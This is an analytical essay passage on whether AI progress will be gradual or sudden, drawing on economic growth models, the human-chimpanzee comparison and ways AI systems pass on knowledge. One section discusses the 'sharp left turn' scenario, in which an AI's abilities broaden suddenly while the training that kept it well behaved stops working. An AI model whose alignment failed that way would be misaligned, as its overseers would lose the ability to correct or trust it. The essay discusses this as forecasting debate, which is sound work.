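Here Y is world output, s measures how effectively people reinvest it, and δ is usually a small loss, as things wear out and people forget. The exponent B determines how growth changes as the economy gets larger. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model for population. With any B above 0, growth accelerates, and output would become infinite in a finite time if this continued.

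Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates that B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories. When the model is projected forward, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

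Roodman doesn't take this literally, because physical limits would prevent it. When he added to his model natural resources that economic activity uses up, one simulation approached an explosion and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries, and could speed up enormously or fail.

The model's errors are more informative about jumps than its overall fit is. In a plain-language account for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman fits the model to data up to 1700 and uses it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier growth. Since 1990, output has been low compared with the predictions four times in a row. Random shocks should not produce such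 runs. Something other than the size of the economy probably sped up growth in the nineteenth century, and something has held it back more recently.

The model has a different problem with the distant past. When Roodman includes data back to 1 million BC, the model implies only about a 2% chance that humanity would ever take off. Our ancestors may have been lucky, but he also doubts that one set of parameters can describe people both before and after language. A change in parameters would fit an early threshold followed by acceleration as the economy grew. He therefore prefers to start in 10,000 BC, so we can't use the estimate of B to determine whether crossing such a threshold mattered.

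Even recent growth may not be exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% by the time it reaches 200. For the distant past, his model suggests linear growth with occasional breaks, where the size of the increments changes. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that this additive pattern also fits professional forecasts better. If they are right, modern economies accelerate only at breaks, so any further acceleration would require another one.

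### How good are the early data?

Most of the case for smooth acceleration before 1500 depends on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Ben Garfinkel reviewed them in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Other datasets are not independent checks. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on the same atlas as Kremer, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, for the centuries before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

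An error in a single population estimate could reverse the trend in growth rates. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so population growth rises from about 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% after it. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, growth instead falls from 0.042% to 0.034%. That figure is 50% higher than Kremer's, and one database that Roodman uses gives an uncertainty of 75% in either direction for AD 1.

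Roodman tested how sensitive B is to errors in the early figures. When he lowered them all, then raised them all, B ranged only from 0.49 to 0.62. But each test shifts all the early figures in the same direction. An error in the figure for a single date makes growth look too fast on one side of that date and too slow on the other, and these tests don't check for that.

Garfinkel concludes that a one-off change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. In the discussion under the essay, he reports that population data up to 1700 give an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, where zero would mean steady exponential growth. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against an exponent of 1, although any exponent above 0 leads to an explosion. This is a good objection to the essay's conclusion but not to the estimate,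 because the estimated range includes zero. The estimate doesn't show that growth was steady either, since the data are too poor to rule out much.

Garfinkel also doubts Kremer's assumption that discovery drove early growth. Farmers could feed more people by clearing forest, acquiring draft animals or planting crops from elsewhere. After 1500, maize and potatoes from the Americas raised populations across Europe and Asia without any new invention there. Farmers in the Americas had bred those crops over thousands of years, so this was still a gain from transmission, but it came from contact between continents and could happen only once.

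Christiano replied that he accepted the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but did not favour separate jumps. He argued that a model with three growth modes has more parameters than Roodman's, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and that it fits the more reliable data after 1500 poorly. Garfinkel answered that a messy transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of clean exponentials.

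They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial societies, including fossil fuel use, education, finance, attitudes to progress and organised research. Christiano objected that if many independent factors each raise growth, they should change at different times and produce a fairly smooth curve. Garfinkel thought they changed over the same few centuries, partly because some caused others. In one account he describes, high wages and cheap coal made it profitable for the English to invent labour-saving machines, and the resulting growth paid for more research.

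Roodman himself thinks the accelerations may have come in episodes and may all be over. Studies that estimate ancient populations from radiocarbon dates suggest that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. If these estimates are reliable, which Garfinkel and Christiano both question, local jumps at different dates could add up to a smooth world total that would not show how suddenly each society changed.

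### Did writing speed up growth?

If better transmission brings repeated gains, growth should speed up after writing, printing and organised science by more than population size can explain. Writing is the hardest to test. The first scripts appeared shortly before 3000 BC. In Kremer's table, population grew 0.069% a year in the millennium before that date, 0.066% in the one after it and 0.062% in the next. The growth rate roughly doubled after 1000 BC.

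These figures are hardly evidence either way, because Garfinkel traces the estimates for this period to a single paragraph. Taken at face value, they count against a large, quick gain from writing, but any gain might have come slowly. A clay tablet can preserve a calculation for centuries, which greatly improves fidelity, but only a small number of scribes could read it. Most farmers and potters went on learning by watching and listening.

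### Printing and the growth of cities

Printing offers a better test because historians know roughly when each city acquired a press. In 2011, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The cities with presses had not grown faster before printing, but between 1500 and 1600 they grew about 60% faster than the others.

Printers may still have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had set up his press. The technique was at first a closely held secret, and it spread as printers who knew it moved away. Distance from Mainz therefore affected a city's chance of getting an early press for reasons that had little to do with its prospects. Cities that were more likely to have a press because they were near Mainz also grew faster.

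This supports a causal effect, but the method works only if distance from Mainz affected later growth solely through printing. Mainz is on the Rhine, a major trade route, and the Reformation began in Germany in 1517, so nearby cities may have differed from distant ones in other ways. Printing probably helped cities grow, but the size of the effect is less certain.

City growth also doesn't necessarily reflect growth in knowledge or total output, since a city with a press might have attracted people who would otherwise have moved to the next town. In Kremer's figures, Europe's population grew by about 0.30% a year in the fifteenth century and 0.21% in the sixteenth. The earlier figure includes recovery from the Black Death, so the fall doesn't show that printing failed. But there was no general acceleration to credit to the press, and much of its benefit may have come later, through science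 and education.

Printing improved fidelity, since scribes make different mistakes in each copy and a press repeats the same text. This mattered most for maps, tables and diagrams, which are hard to copy by hand. But fidelity can't easily explain Dittmar's result, because a book printed in Venice contained the same words when somebody read it in a town without a press. The difference was the cost of getting it there, since books were heavy and expensive to transport. Local presses also brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together.

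Lower cost is therefore the most likely source of the gain, and wider reach followed from it. The price of books fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. The historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated that western Europe produced about three million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts it had produced in the fourteenth century. In the minimal model of loss and gain, fidelity can never exceed 1, but cheaper books can keep helping after fidelity stops improving because they let more people build on existing knowledge, which raises *a*. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's use of printing as a counterexample to a one-time threshold, but only for further gains in access.

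### Organised science

Knowledge had spread mostly from neighbour to neighbour, as seeds and tools did, until scientific journals let specialists who had never met share results quickly. Hanson cites counts in which the number of journals and scientific societies doubled about every 30 years from 1650 to 1750, while world output in 1750 was taking roughly a century to double. Journals have since doubled about every 15 years. Hanson suggests, as a weak possibility, that journals and societies were the small, fast-growing part of the economy that later became the industrial mode.

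The timing supports this a little, since the number of journals began growing quickly before output did. But the number of journals measures scientific activity, not how much people learned from it, and both could have grown because more people were free to do research.

Other causes could explain the nineteenth-century surge that Roodman's model did not predict. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) combines Kremer's feedback between people and ideas with improvements in institutions. In its simulated economy, the most important factor in the change to modern growth was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors. A larger share would speed up discovery even if knowledge spread no better than before. World growth figures can't separate the effect of rewarding inventors from the effect of spreading knowledge better, because patents, journals, schools and factories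 all became more common over the same period.

### Can past growth predict the effect of better minds?

Hanson sets aside the details of AI and asks how large and how fast earlier transitions were, a method forecasters call the outside view. It is a useful check on a detailed story that sounds convincing. People before the Industrial Revolution would have found its consequences as hard to believe as an economy that doubles every two weeks is now.

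Yudkowsky replies in his 2013 paper with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. In 1976, Lucas warned that a pattern in past data may disappear when a government bases policy on it, because people change their behaviour in response. For example, higher inflation may go with lower unemployment until workers learn to expect inflation and demand higher wages. Likewise, a growth curve that people produced while their brains stayed nearly the same may not hold when the minds doing the research get faster or better.

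Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times faster than human ones, so that a year of thinking takes about 31 seconds. Such minds would presumably need less than the year and a half that human engineers took to design each new generation of computer chips. But they would still have to wait for factories and experiments, so we shouldn't assume that everything would go a million times faster.

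The Lucas critique is a strong objection to using past growth rates as a limit on AI. It is weaker against Hanson, who expects a new mode to break the old trend and extrapolates only the size of the break. But the transitions to farming and industry both happened without much change in brains, so they are weak evidence of how large a break better minds would cause. The critique applies equally to anyone who uses Roodman's curve to predict an explosion. If the process that produced the curve changes, growth could end up above or below it.

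Yudkowsky also warns against picking one favoured curve and extending it. The models here each fit some part of the record, but their forecasts differ widely. Roodman's curve reaches infinity around 2047, Hanson's modes lead to doublings every few weeks, and Philippon's straight lines imply that percentage growth keeps falling until the next break. Yudkowsky would prefer a causal model that explains several historical records at once, which is harder to build but also harder to adjust to get a desired answer.

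To count as tested by economic history, a model should reproduce almost no growth before farming and a more than hundredfold increase afterwards, with brains held nearly constant. It should explain why separated regions ended up so far apart, why nineteenth-century growth exceeded the earlier trend, and why growth has slowed since the 1970s despite more people and far more researchers. It should do this without new parameters for each period, and predict some data it was not fitted to, as Hanson attempted with the twentieth century. It also needs separate terms for how capable people are and how well they share knowledge, although economic history would test the second term far better than the first.

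## Does the rise of humans give a reason to expect a sudden jump in AI?

Economic history can't show how much better brains would add, because brains hardly changed while economies grew. Humans and chimpanzees do have different brains, so people who expect a sudden jump in AI often argue from that comparison instead. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains. They are three to four times as large, with few differences in how they work.
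2. Humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees.
3. A modest improvement in a mind can therefore bring a vast gain in what it achieves.
4. AI development resembles evolution in the relevant way, so at some point a modest improvement in AI will bring a vast gain too.

AI developers can make modest improvements quickly. A company that doubled its training computation every six months would quadruple it in a year, while our ancestors' brains took millions of years to grow by a similar factor.

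Progress can be fast without being sudden in this sense. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep but rises continuously. In Tom Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. The chimpanzee argument is instead that a small increase in capability will bring a disproportionately large increase in achievement.

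### How much of the gap came from brains?

People began farming about 12,000 years ago, so our ancestors lived without farms, cities or writing for about 99.8% of the time since they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) points out that the great leap in human understanding unfolded gradually from the first humans onwards and sped up in recent centuries, rather than coming soon after the split. Vinding attributes it to cultural evolution as much as to biological evolution.

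Humans 100,000 years ago had fire, better tools than chimpanzees and probably language, but nothing like a Moon rocket. The difference between human and chimpanzee brains was already about as large as it is now. The apparent return on a better brain therefore depends on when the two species are compared, and most of the return seen today accumulated after human brains had stopped growing.

Yudkowsky, who wrote a long response in 2021 to Christiano's case for gradual takeoff, sees the same history differently. Brains that evolved for making hand-axes and outwitting other people were good enough to design a nuclear power station, with no further change to the brain. On this view, the improvement in brains made such achievements possible, and culture took a while to produce them. That is reasonable, but it changes the third step of the argument. The modest improvement did not bring a vast gain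 until people had accumulated knowledge for thousands of generations, which is sudden only on the timescale of evolution.

*Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* (Berglund 2020) attributes the human leap to a change in the mechanism of improvement, from biological to cultural evolution. Savings illustrate the difference between changing the mechanism and doing better under the old one. Someone who puts £1,000 a year in a drawer has £60,000 after 60 years. Saving £1,100 a year instead would give them £66,000, but putting £1,000 a year into an account that pays 5% interest would give them about £354,000.

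The comparison with humans holds only if AI goes through a similar change of mechanism. Berglund's candidates include an AI that repeatedly improves its own code, and very fast coordination among AI systems. Both are possible, but the evidence for them has to come from studying AI, not from comparing humans with chimpanzees.

### What natural selection was selecting for

In 2018, Christiano objected to the last step of the argument, that AI development resembles evolution. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees that were good at science, technology or accumulating culture. The abilities chimpanzees need to survive overlap only partly with those needed for engineering, so there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at engineering but done little for their survival.

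Suppose a breeder has selected dogs for their coats for a century and then begins to select for herding. The first few litters may improve greatly, because nobody has used up the easy improvements. A breeder who has selected for herding all along gets smaller gains from each litter. Christiano thinks AI developers are like the second breeder, because they select for usefulness from the start, so he expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

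Natural selection also can't favour an ability because distant descendants will need it. It acts mainly on individuals, whereas culture mostly benefits groups. A woman who teaches her neighbours to make glue helps all of them but may gain little herself.

Christiano adds that the more probable this explanation is, the less we can learn about intelligence from the rise of humans. Suppose that, even if intelligence has no inherent tendency to jump, there was a 50% chance that natural selection would neglect culture and then produce a sudden rise like ours. The rise of humans can then at most double the odds that intelligence does have such a tendency. Someone who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should end no higher than 33%. If that chance were only 10%, the odds could increase tenfold, and the same person could end at 71%.

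### Why do other animals lack advanced culture?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo gave a 50% chance of being true. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to their systems, which Ngo gave a 30% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%, although Ngo warned that both are hard to define precisely.

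Ngo then considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability that it matters most | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| These skills aren't very useful without near-human general and social abilities | 40% | Usefulness may rise abruptly |
| Natural selection didn't directly favour them | 45% | Christiano's reply works |
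| They are too complex to evolve without near-human general and social abilities | 15% | New skills may come quickly once others are in place |

These are very rough guesses, but together they give 55% to explanations that make a jump in AI more likely.

Evolution may have failed to select for language because using it takes at least two animals. A speaker can lie, and a listener who learns something useful may never give anything back. But Ngo notes that many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite such problems, often by starting with relatives. If simple culture would have been even more useful to chimpanzees than altruism, it is odd that culture didn't start the same way. Ngo still gives this explanation the most weight, because a few thousand years of selective breeding might well produce chimpanzees with useful cultural skills.

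The breeding experiment would be hard to interpret even if somebody ran it. A breeder who selected the best imitators would probably also be selecting for memory and patience, so success wouldn't show that culture was the only thing missing. The simulations of brains and culture described earlier give some support to the view that culture isn't useful at first, since social learning took hold in them only after capable individuals had discovered things worth copying.

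### Could developers overlook something just as simple?

Even if natural selection neglected something simple, AI developers could do the same. Ngo's example is neural networks, which most of the field dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it would help chimpanzees enormously.

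*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a reply to Ngo, says that the important difference between evolution and AI developers is what they select for, not how skilfully they pursue it. Evolution selected for short-term survival, which culture did little to improve, while developers select for usefulness, and culture adds a lot to that. This is a good reason to expect developers to adopt a useful idea once they know about it. But if nobody thinks of the idea for twenty years, there may still be a jump when somebody does.

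AI Impacts has found that such jumps are rare in other technologies, even though researchers in those fields presumably overlook ideas too. Ngo doubted that the comparison was fair, because people design only the broad outline of a modern AI system, and training on large computers determines the rest. Suppose an idea doubles performance on a small computer but multiplies it by ten on a large one. If researchers find it early, they get a doubling and then gradual gains as computers improve, but if they find it late, they get the tenfold gain all at once. Other ideas matter less as computing power grows, so finding them late produces a smaller jump. Ngo thought AI had probably moved towards the pattern in which ideas matter more with more computing power, but was very uncertain.

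Developers also can't easily see what a neural network lacks, and may not be able to train it for the ability they want. They might instead train it on whatever is easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over to other work. They would then be selecting for something other than usefulness, as evolution did.

In a footnote, Ngo gives a good reason why the economic value of AI might still rise gradually. People can do the parts of a job that an AI can't. A program that sorts invoices is useful even if it can't telephone a supplier, but an ape that can do only nine-tenths of what it needs to survive will die. Overall, Ngo calls Christiano's argument "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing".

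### Yudkowsky's response to Christiano

In his 2021 response, Yudkowsky accepts part of Christiano's point. Evolution wasn't selecting for general ability, so we should expect at least a somewhat different curve when developers do select for it. But that curve need not be smooth. Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance, because Christiano gives reasons to set the human case aside and then goes back to expecting smooth progress, without deriving it from any account of how research effort turns into capability.

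His positive argument is that natural selection changes a species by adding a few genes at a time, yet humans became able to learn chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, none of which our ancestors had practised. So some fairly small change to an ape's mind must open up many fields together, whatever natural selection was favouring when it happened. If evolution could produce such a change by accident, AI researchers might too.

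Christiano's point about selection doesn't answer this, because it explains only why the change took so long to appear. But Yudkowsky assumes that the new genes opened up those fields. For most of our species' existence, people with the same genes knew no metallurgy. The genes let people learn from others and add to what they learned, and much of the breadth of human abilities came from the knowledge that accumulated. His argument shows that a small change can eventually have wide effects, but not that an AI developer who made such a change would see most of them at once.

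Yudkowsky also rejects the assumption that a system with nearly all the parts needed for an achievement should get nearly all the way there. Chimpanzees have brains similar to ours, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, contained few new ideas but played much better than earlier trends had suggested. This is a good reason not to predict a system's performance from the number of new ideas in it, though Go may also fit Christiano's account if earlier developers had put little effort and computing power into it.

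Yudkowsky allowed that AI might take a smoother path than evolution did. He thought GPT-3 and the game-playing system MuZero were less deeply intelligent than a chimpanzee but could already handle a wide range of tasks, because they had learned shallower patterns from far more data. This concession matters more now, because AI has progressed from GPT-3 to systems that lead a share of AI research, with many useful models in between.

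### What happens to a lifetime's learning?

Pope's 2023 essay offers an explanation of the human leap and argues that nothing similar will happen in AI training. It disputes the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the training that kept it well behaved stops working.

According to Pope, an animal's brain adjusts itself billions of times as the animal learns, and then the animal dies and the learning is lost. All that remains is a slight change in the population's genes. Human culture rescues some of the learning. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

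2 updates × about 630 million seconds ≈ 1.2 billion updates

If only 1 in 10,000 of these survives in the shared culture, each generation still passes on more than 100,000 updates, compared with one from evolution. On this estimate, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biology, so progress would have sped up enormously once culture began to accumulate, even if brains were improving only gradually.

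The conclusion doesn't depend much on the share of brain updates that survives. If it were 1 in a million, each generation would still pass on more than 1,000 updates. The argument is weakest in assuming that brain updates and evolutionary updates are comparable. One generation of natural selection can change the frequencies of many genes across a whole population, while many brain updates may record nothing worth keeping. Pope thinks a brain update probably carries more information than an evolutionary one, but nobody has measured either. Culture clearly changes much faster than genes do, but the factor of 100,000 is only an illustration.

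Pope argues that AI developers have no such waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of small ones and deleting each while keeping only a slight change in the design. They often start the next model from scratch, but it uses far more computation than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would save little.

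A commenter on Pope's essay wondered whether newer reasoning models have brought back the waste, since a model may work through a hard problem at great length and then discard its working. Another commenter replied that developers can train the model on that working, while evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. Developers can do this, but how much of the learning they actually keep is a separate question.

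### Did animals already have ways to pass on what they learned?

In October 2023, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied that Pope's account of evolution was speculative at best. Animals pass on information in many ways besides genes. They imitate their parents, inherit useful microbes and hormonal signals, and live in surroundings that earlier generations have altered, such as a beaver's dam. In some parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which looks like a substantial capacity for imitation. Kulveit asked why no animal had taken advantage of these abilities if passing on more learning was so valuable.

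Kulveit suggests that culture was a new kind of search. Ideas that spread from brain to brain compete and change much as genes do, but faster. Once each idea produced more than one copy on average, a second evolutionary process began, which led to the use of fire, symbolic language and trade. The start of this process may have mattered more than the number of ideas that brains could pass on.

Kulveit illustrates how a small missing piece could cause a jump by imagining a 128-bit spell that makes any ancestor who recites it 50% fitter. The spell is only about as long as 16 typed characters, so animals could easily have had the capacity to pass it on. But there are about 3 × 10^38 possible strings of that length, and the animals gain nothing until one of them finds the right string by chance. If early culture was like this, better transmission alone would not have brought the gain, and an AI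 developer might come across a comparable missing piece.

Pope answers that the older channels already carried all they could, so they gave each generation a fixed advantage that didn't grow over time. Suppose genes add 1 unit of useful information per generation, and parents teach each child the same 50 units. After 1,000 generations, each animal has 1,050 units, compared with 1,000 from genes alone. If each generation could instead add 50 new units to what it was taught, the total would be 51,000.

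This is a good answer to the claim that older channels refute Pope's account. Beavers build dams, but they have no dam-building tradition that improves over the centuries. But this answer doesn't explain what ended the saturation. If the cause was a small change, such as slightly more flexible language, then Kulveit's objection still applies, because a small change had an enormous effect. Pope explains well why the effect was so large, but we don't know what triggered it.

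Pope also concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress, because we understand the mechanism behind the human leap and it doesn't apply to AI. He compares the case to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers have nothing to learn from it. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because every case has its own mechanism. The comparison also fails if Kulveit is right that we don't understand the human leap, because in Pope's example the cause of the explosions is known.

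### Passing on ideas is only part of progress

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to the details of AI training but thinks Pope leaves out most of what makes culture grow. In Byrnes's account, progress requires people to produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Language models are very good at passing on ideas, but if they can't reliably tell good ideas from bad, passing on more ideas mostly spreads nonsense.

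Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without new data or a computer to check their proofs, because they can tell which ideas make sense. People use the same kind of judgement in law, business and philosophy, where no program can confirm that an answer is right. In January 2025, Byrnes thought no publicly available AI had the whole combination to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake in its reasoning, but it had no good way to remove the mistake from its permanent knowledge.

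AI systems have since settled several mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so they can go well beyond what people have written. But mathematics gives unusually clear feedback. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a gap between AI performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, which suggests that in late 2026 AI systems still lacked some of the judgement Byrnes describes.

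If AI gains that ability, Byrnes expects a large change, but probably not within a single training run. He thinks a transition of perhaps a couple of years is more likely, which would be far shorter than the human transition but long enough for several generations of models.

### AI starts with human knowledge

*Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis* argues that the main cause of the human jump is absent for AI because humanity's written knowledge already exists. Apes had to get past the startup problem because they had hardly any culture to learn from, whereas language models had a vast amount of text from the beginning. Each improvement in their ability to use that text brings some benefit immediately, and the text doesn't grow much faster until AI adds a lot to human knowledge. Progress should therefore be gradual until then.

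This argument is persuasive about learning to use language, where models have improved in many steps, but less so about an ability that models still lack. A reply to Pope argues that AI may reach a threshold of understanding beyond which everything it has read suddenly becomes much more useful. Early humans who learned to reason better had few facts to reason about, and their descendants spent thousands of years collecting more. An AI that made the same improvement would already have the facts.

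Suppose the new ability is to notice when two known facts together solve a problem. A band of hunters who know 1,000 facts can form about 500,000 pairs. A model that stores a million facts can form about 500 billion, which is a million times as many pairs from a thousand times as many facts. Most pairs are useless, and somebody still has to test the promising ones, but the model could gain much more than the hunters as soon as it acquires the ability.

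Inherited knowledge can therefore make a jump less likely if the necessary abilities arrive gradually, or larger if they arrive suddenly. There is some reason to think they would arrive gradually. Another commenter pointed out that developers can use today's models to select better training data for the next ones, so AI would get some of the benefit of better judgement before it had the full ability.

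### More than one acceleration

Pope's explanation covers the speedup when culture began to accumulate, but human progress sped up again later. One commenter asked why large farming societies became so much more capable than other groups when all of them already had language and culture. Lists of prehistoric innovations and estimates of economic growth also suggest more than one acceleration, although the dates are rough.

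The later accelerations weaken the original argument from chimpanzees, because they happened without much change in brains. They also count against the idea that humans gained once from ending a great waste, with nothing comparable left to gain. In Kremer's model, growth keeps speeding up because more people discover more things. AI developers can increase the number of minds much faster than farmers could, by running more copies of a model. This source of acceleration doesn't depend on a missing ability or on training resembling evolution.

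### The version that survives

The rise of humans does not show that a slightly better brain is enough to produce vastly greater achievements, because many generations of culture also contributed to them. Barnett describes culture as a change from zero to one, which also explains the rise of humans without implying that the next small improvement will have a similar effect.

The rise of humans is good evidence that a small change can have a very large effect when it supplies the one necessary part missing from a process that builds on its own results. In humans, that part may have been language, accurate copying or something else. Their rise is not good evidence that AI lacks exactly one such part or that developers are about to find it.

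The automation of AI research could produce this effect. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 99% of a project instantly, the 1% left to people still limits the whole project to a hundred times its old pace. A modest improvement in the AI might let it do the last 1% too, and then people would no longer limit the speed. Experiments and computing power would still limit it, but this argument at least depends on measurable facts about AI research.

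People who expect a jump now rely more on the argument that AI will improve AI than on the comparison between humans and apes. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, for example, forecasts a profound jump in capabilities from this feedback loop, which it predicts will start within two to ten years.

The record through 2026 fits Christiano's picture better than a version of the chimpanzee argument in which AI is nearly useless until the jump. AI became useful in many jobs while it still had obvious gaps, which people filled, as Ngo suggested they might. The recent acceleration has been very fast, but it has come in stages rather than in a leap from one model to the next, with Claude taking over a growing share of Anthropic's research during 2026.

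The same record doesn't rule out a later jump, because a process may look smooth until somebody supplies a missing part. Fermi's nearly finished reactor produced almost no power an hour before it sustained its first chain reaction. Lasting memory and judgement on open-ended questions are two plausible missing parts in AI. A developer who supplied either would add it to systems that already have most of humanity's written knowledge and can run in many copies.

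## Can AI systems gain again by passing on knowledge better than humans do?

In their 2025 interview, Patel suggested to Henrich that AIs might pull ahead of humans as humans pulled ahead of other apes, by being far better at passing on what they learn. Patel meant future AIs that can do anything a person can do at a computer. Such AIs could copy everything they know, whereas every human child has to start from the beginning. They could also send each other the contents of their minds without putting them into words, and their numbers could grow almost without limit. Henrich and Muthukrishna call a connected population a "collective brain" because they see it as the source of innovation. Patel suggested that humanity would be like the isolated Tasmanians compared with the AIs' collective brain.

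Patel gave SpaceX as an example. Nobody knows how to copy the company, and even SpaceX may lose what makes it work as people leave. If all its staff were AIs, somebody could save a snapshot of the company at its best, make a thousand copies and set them to work on every hardware problem in the world.

### A faster start, a higher ceiling or faster discovery

Better transmission could give a group of AIs a faster start, raise the most it can ever know, or permanently raise its rate of discovery. A short test can easily confuse these. Take the minimal model of loss and gain, with a population that keeps 99% of its knowledge each round and makes one discovery a round from scratch. Its ceiling is 100 units. The table changes one thing at a time:

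| Change | Knowledge after 50 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 99 |
| Starts with 50 units instead of 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Keeps 99.5% each round | 44 | 184 |
| Also discovers 2% of what it already knows each round | 64 | about 14,400 |

The head start makes almost no difference in the end, although it looks like the best of the three changes after 50 rounds. To repeat the step from apes to humans, AIs would need a gain like the one in the bottom row. Exact copying alone can't produce that, because retention can't exceed 100%.

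### Four channels

AIs can already pass on knowledge in several ways, which differ most in what happens to what one running copy learns while working.

| Channel | What it carries | What it loses | Cost and delay | Does it keep what one copy learned on the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a trained model | Everything training put into it | Nothing | Minutes, plus chips to run the copy | No |
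| Training on another model's outputs | Whatever the outputs show | Rare cases and abilities the outputs don't reveal | A new training run, so days to months | Only if that copy wrote the outputs |
| Shared notes and code | What a copy wrote down | Skill it didn't put into words | Cheap and almost immediate | In part |
| Very long inputs | The whole record of the work | Whatever doesn't fit or the model overlooks | Immediate, but every copy has to process it | Yes, as long as the record fits |

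A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second can send all of them in 80 seconds. No human teacher can copy knowledge to a student this way. But the weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so if one of a thousand copies spends a week working out a hospital's billing system, the other 999 and any new copies learn nothing from it.

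Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with filters that flag attempts by outsiders to distill it. Anthropic would have little reason to add these filters if the outputs carried little of value, though this doesn't tell us how much they carry. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the base price of Fable 5.1 as $50 per million tokens of output, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. A billion tokens of training text would therefore cost an outsider only about $50,000, not including the cost of training.

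The base price of $10 per million tokens also applies to long inputs. If the copy at the hospital leaves a million-token record, it costs $10 for one other copy to read it and $10,000 for a thousand to do so. Axios reports that Anthropic cut its charge for reusing text the model has already processed by 75%, which makes rereading the same record cheaper. A short note costs far less to read, but it contains only what the first copy selected. The developer can instead train the lesson into the next model's weights so that no copy has to read anything, but this takes much longer.

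### Do AI systems keep what they learn at work?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests whether AI systems get better with experience in six fields, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. It scores higher if it uses fewer searches, so it benefits from remembering what the labels mean. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

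Each system did the tasks both with and without its earlier experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its input did best, achieving 25.4% of the improvement still possible. At that rate, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience would score about 55 with it, which leaves most of the benefit of experience unused. Systems often kept relying on an early conclusion after feedback had shown it to be wrong.

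Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than software designed to manage memories, but their results only partly support this. Sonnet 4.6 gained less, 18.2%, when it kept notes instead of its full history. But GPT-5.4 gained about 20% both with its full history and with Mem0, a program that picks out memories and retrieves the relevant ones, at almost the same cost. With another program, which maintains a playbook of lessons, GPT-5.4 gained only 8.6% at more than three times the cost.

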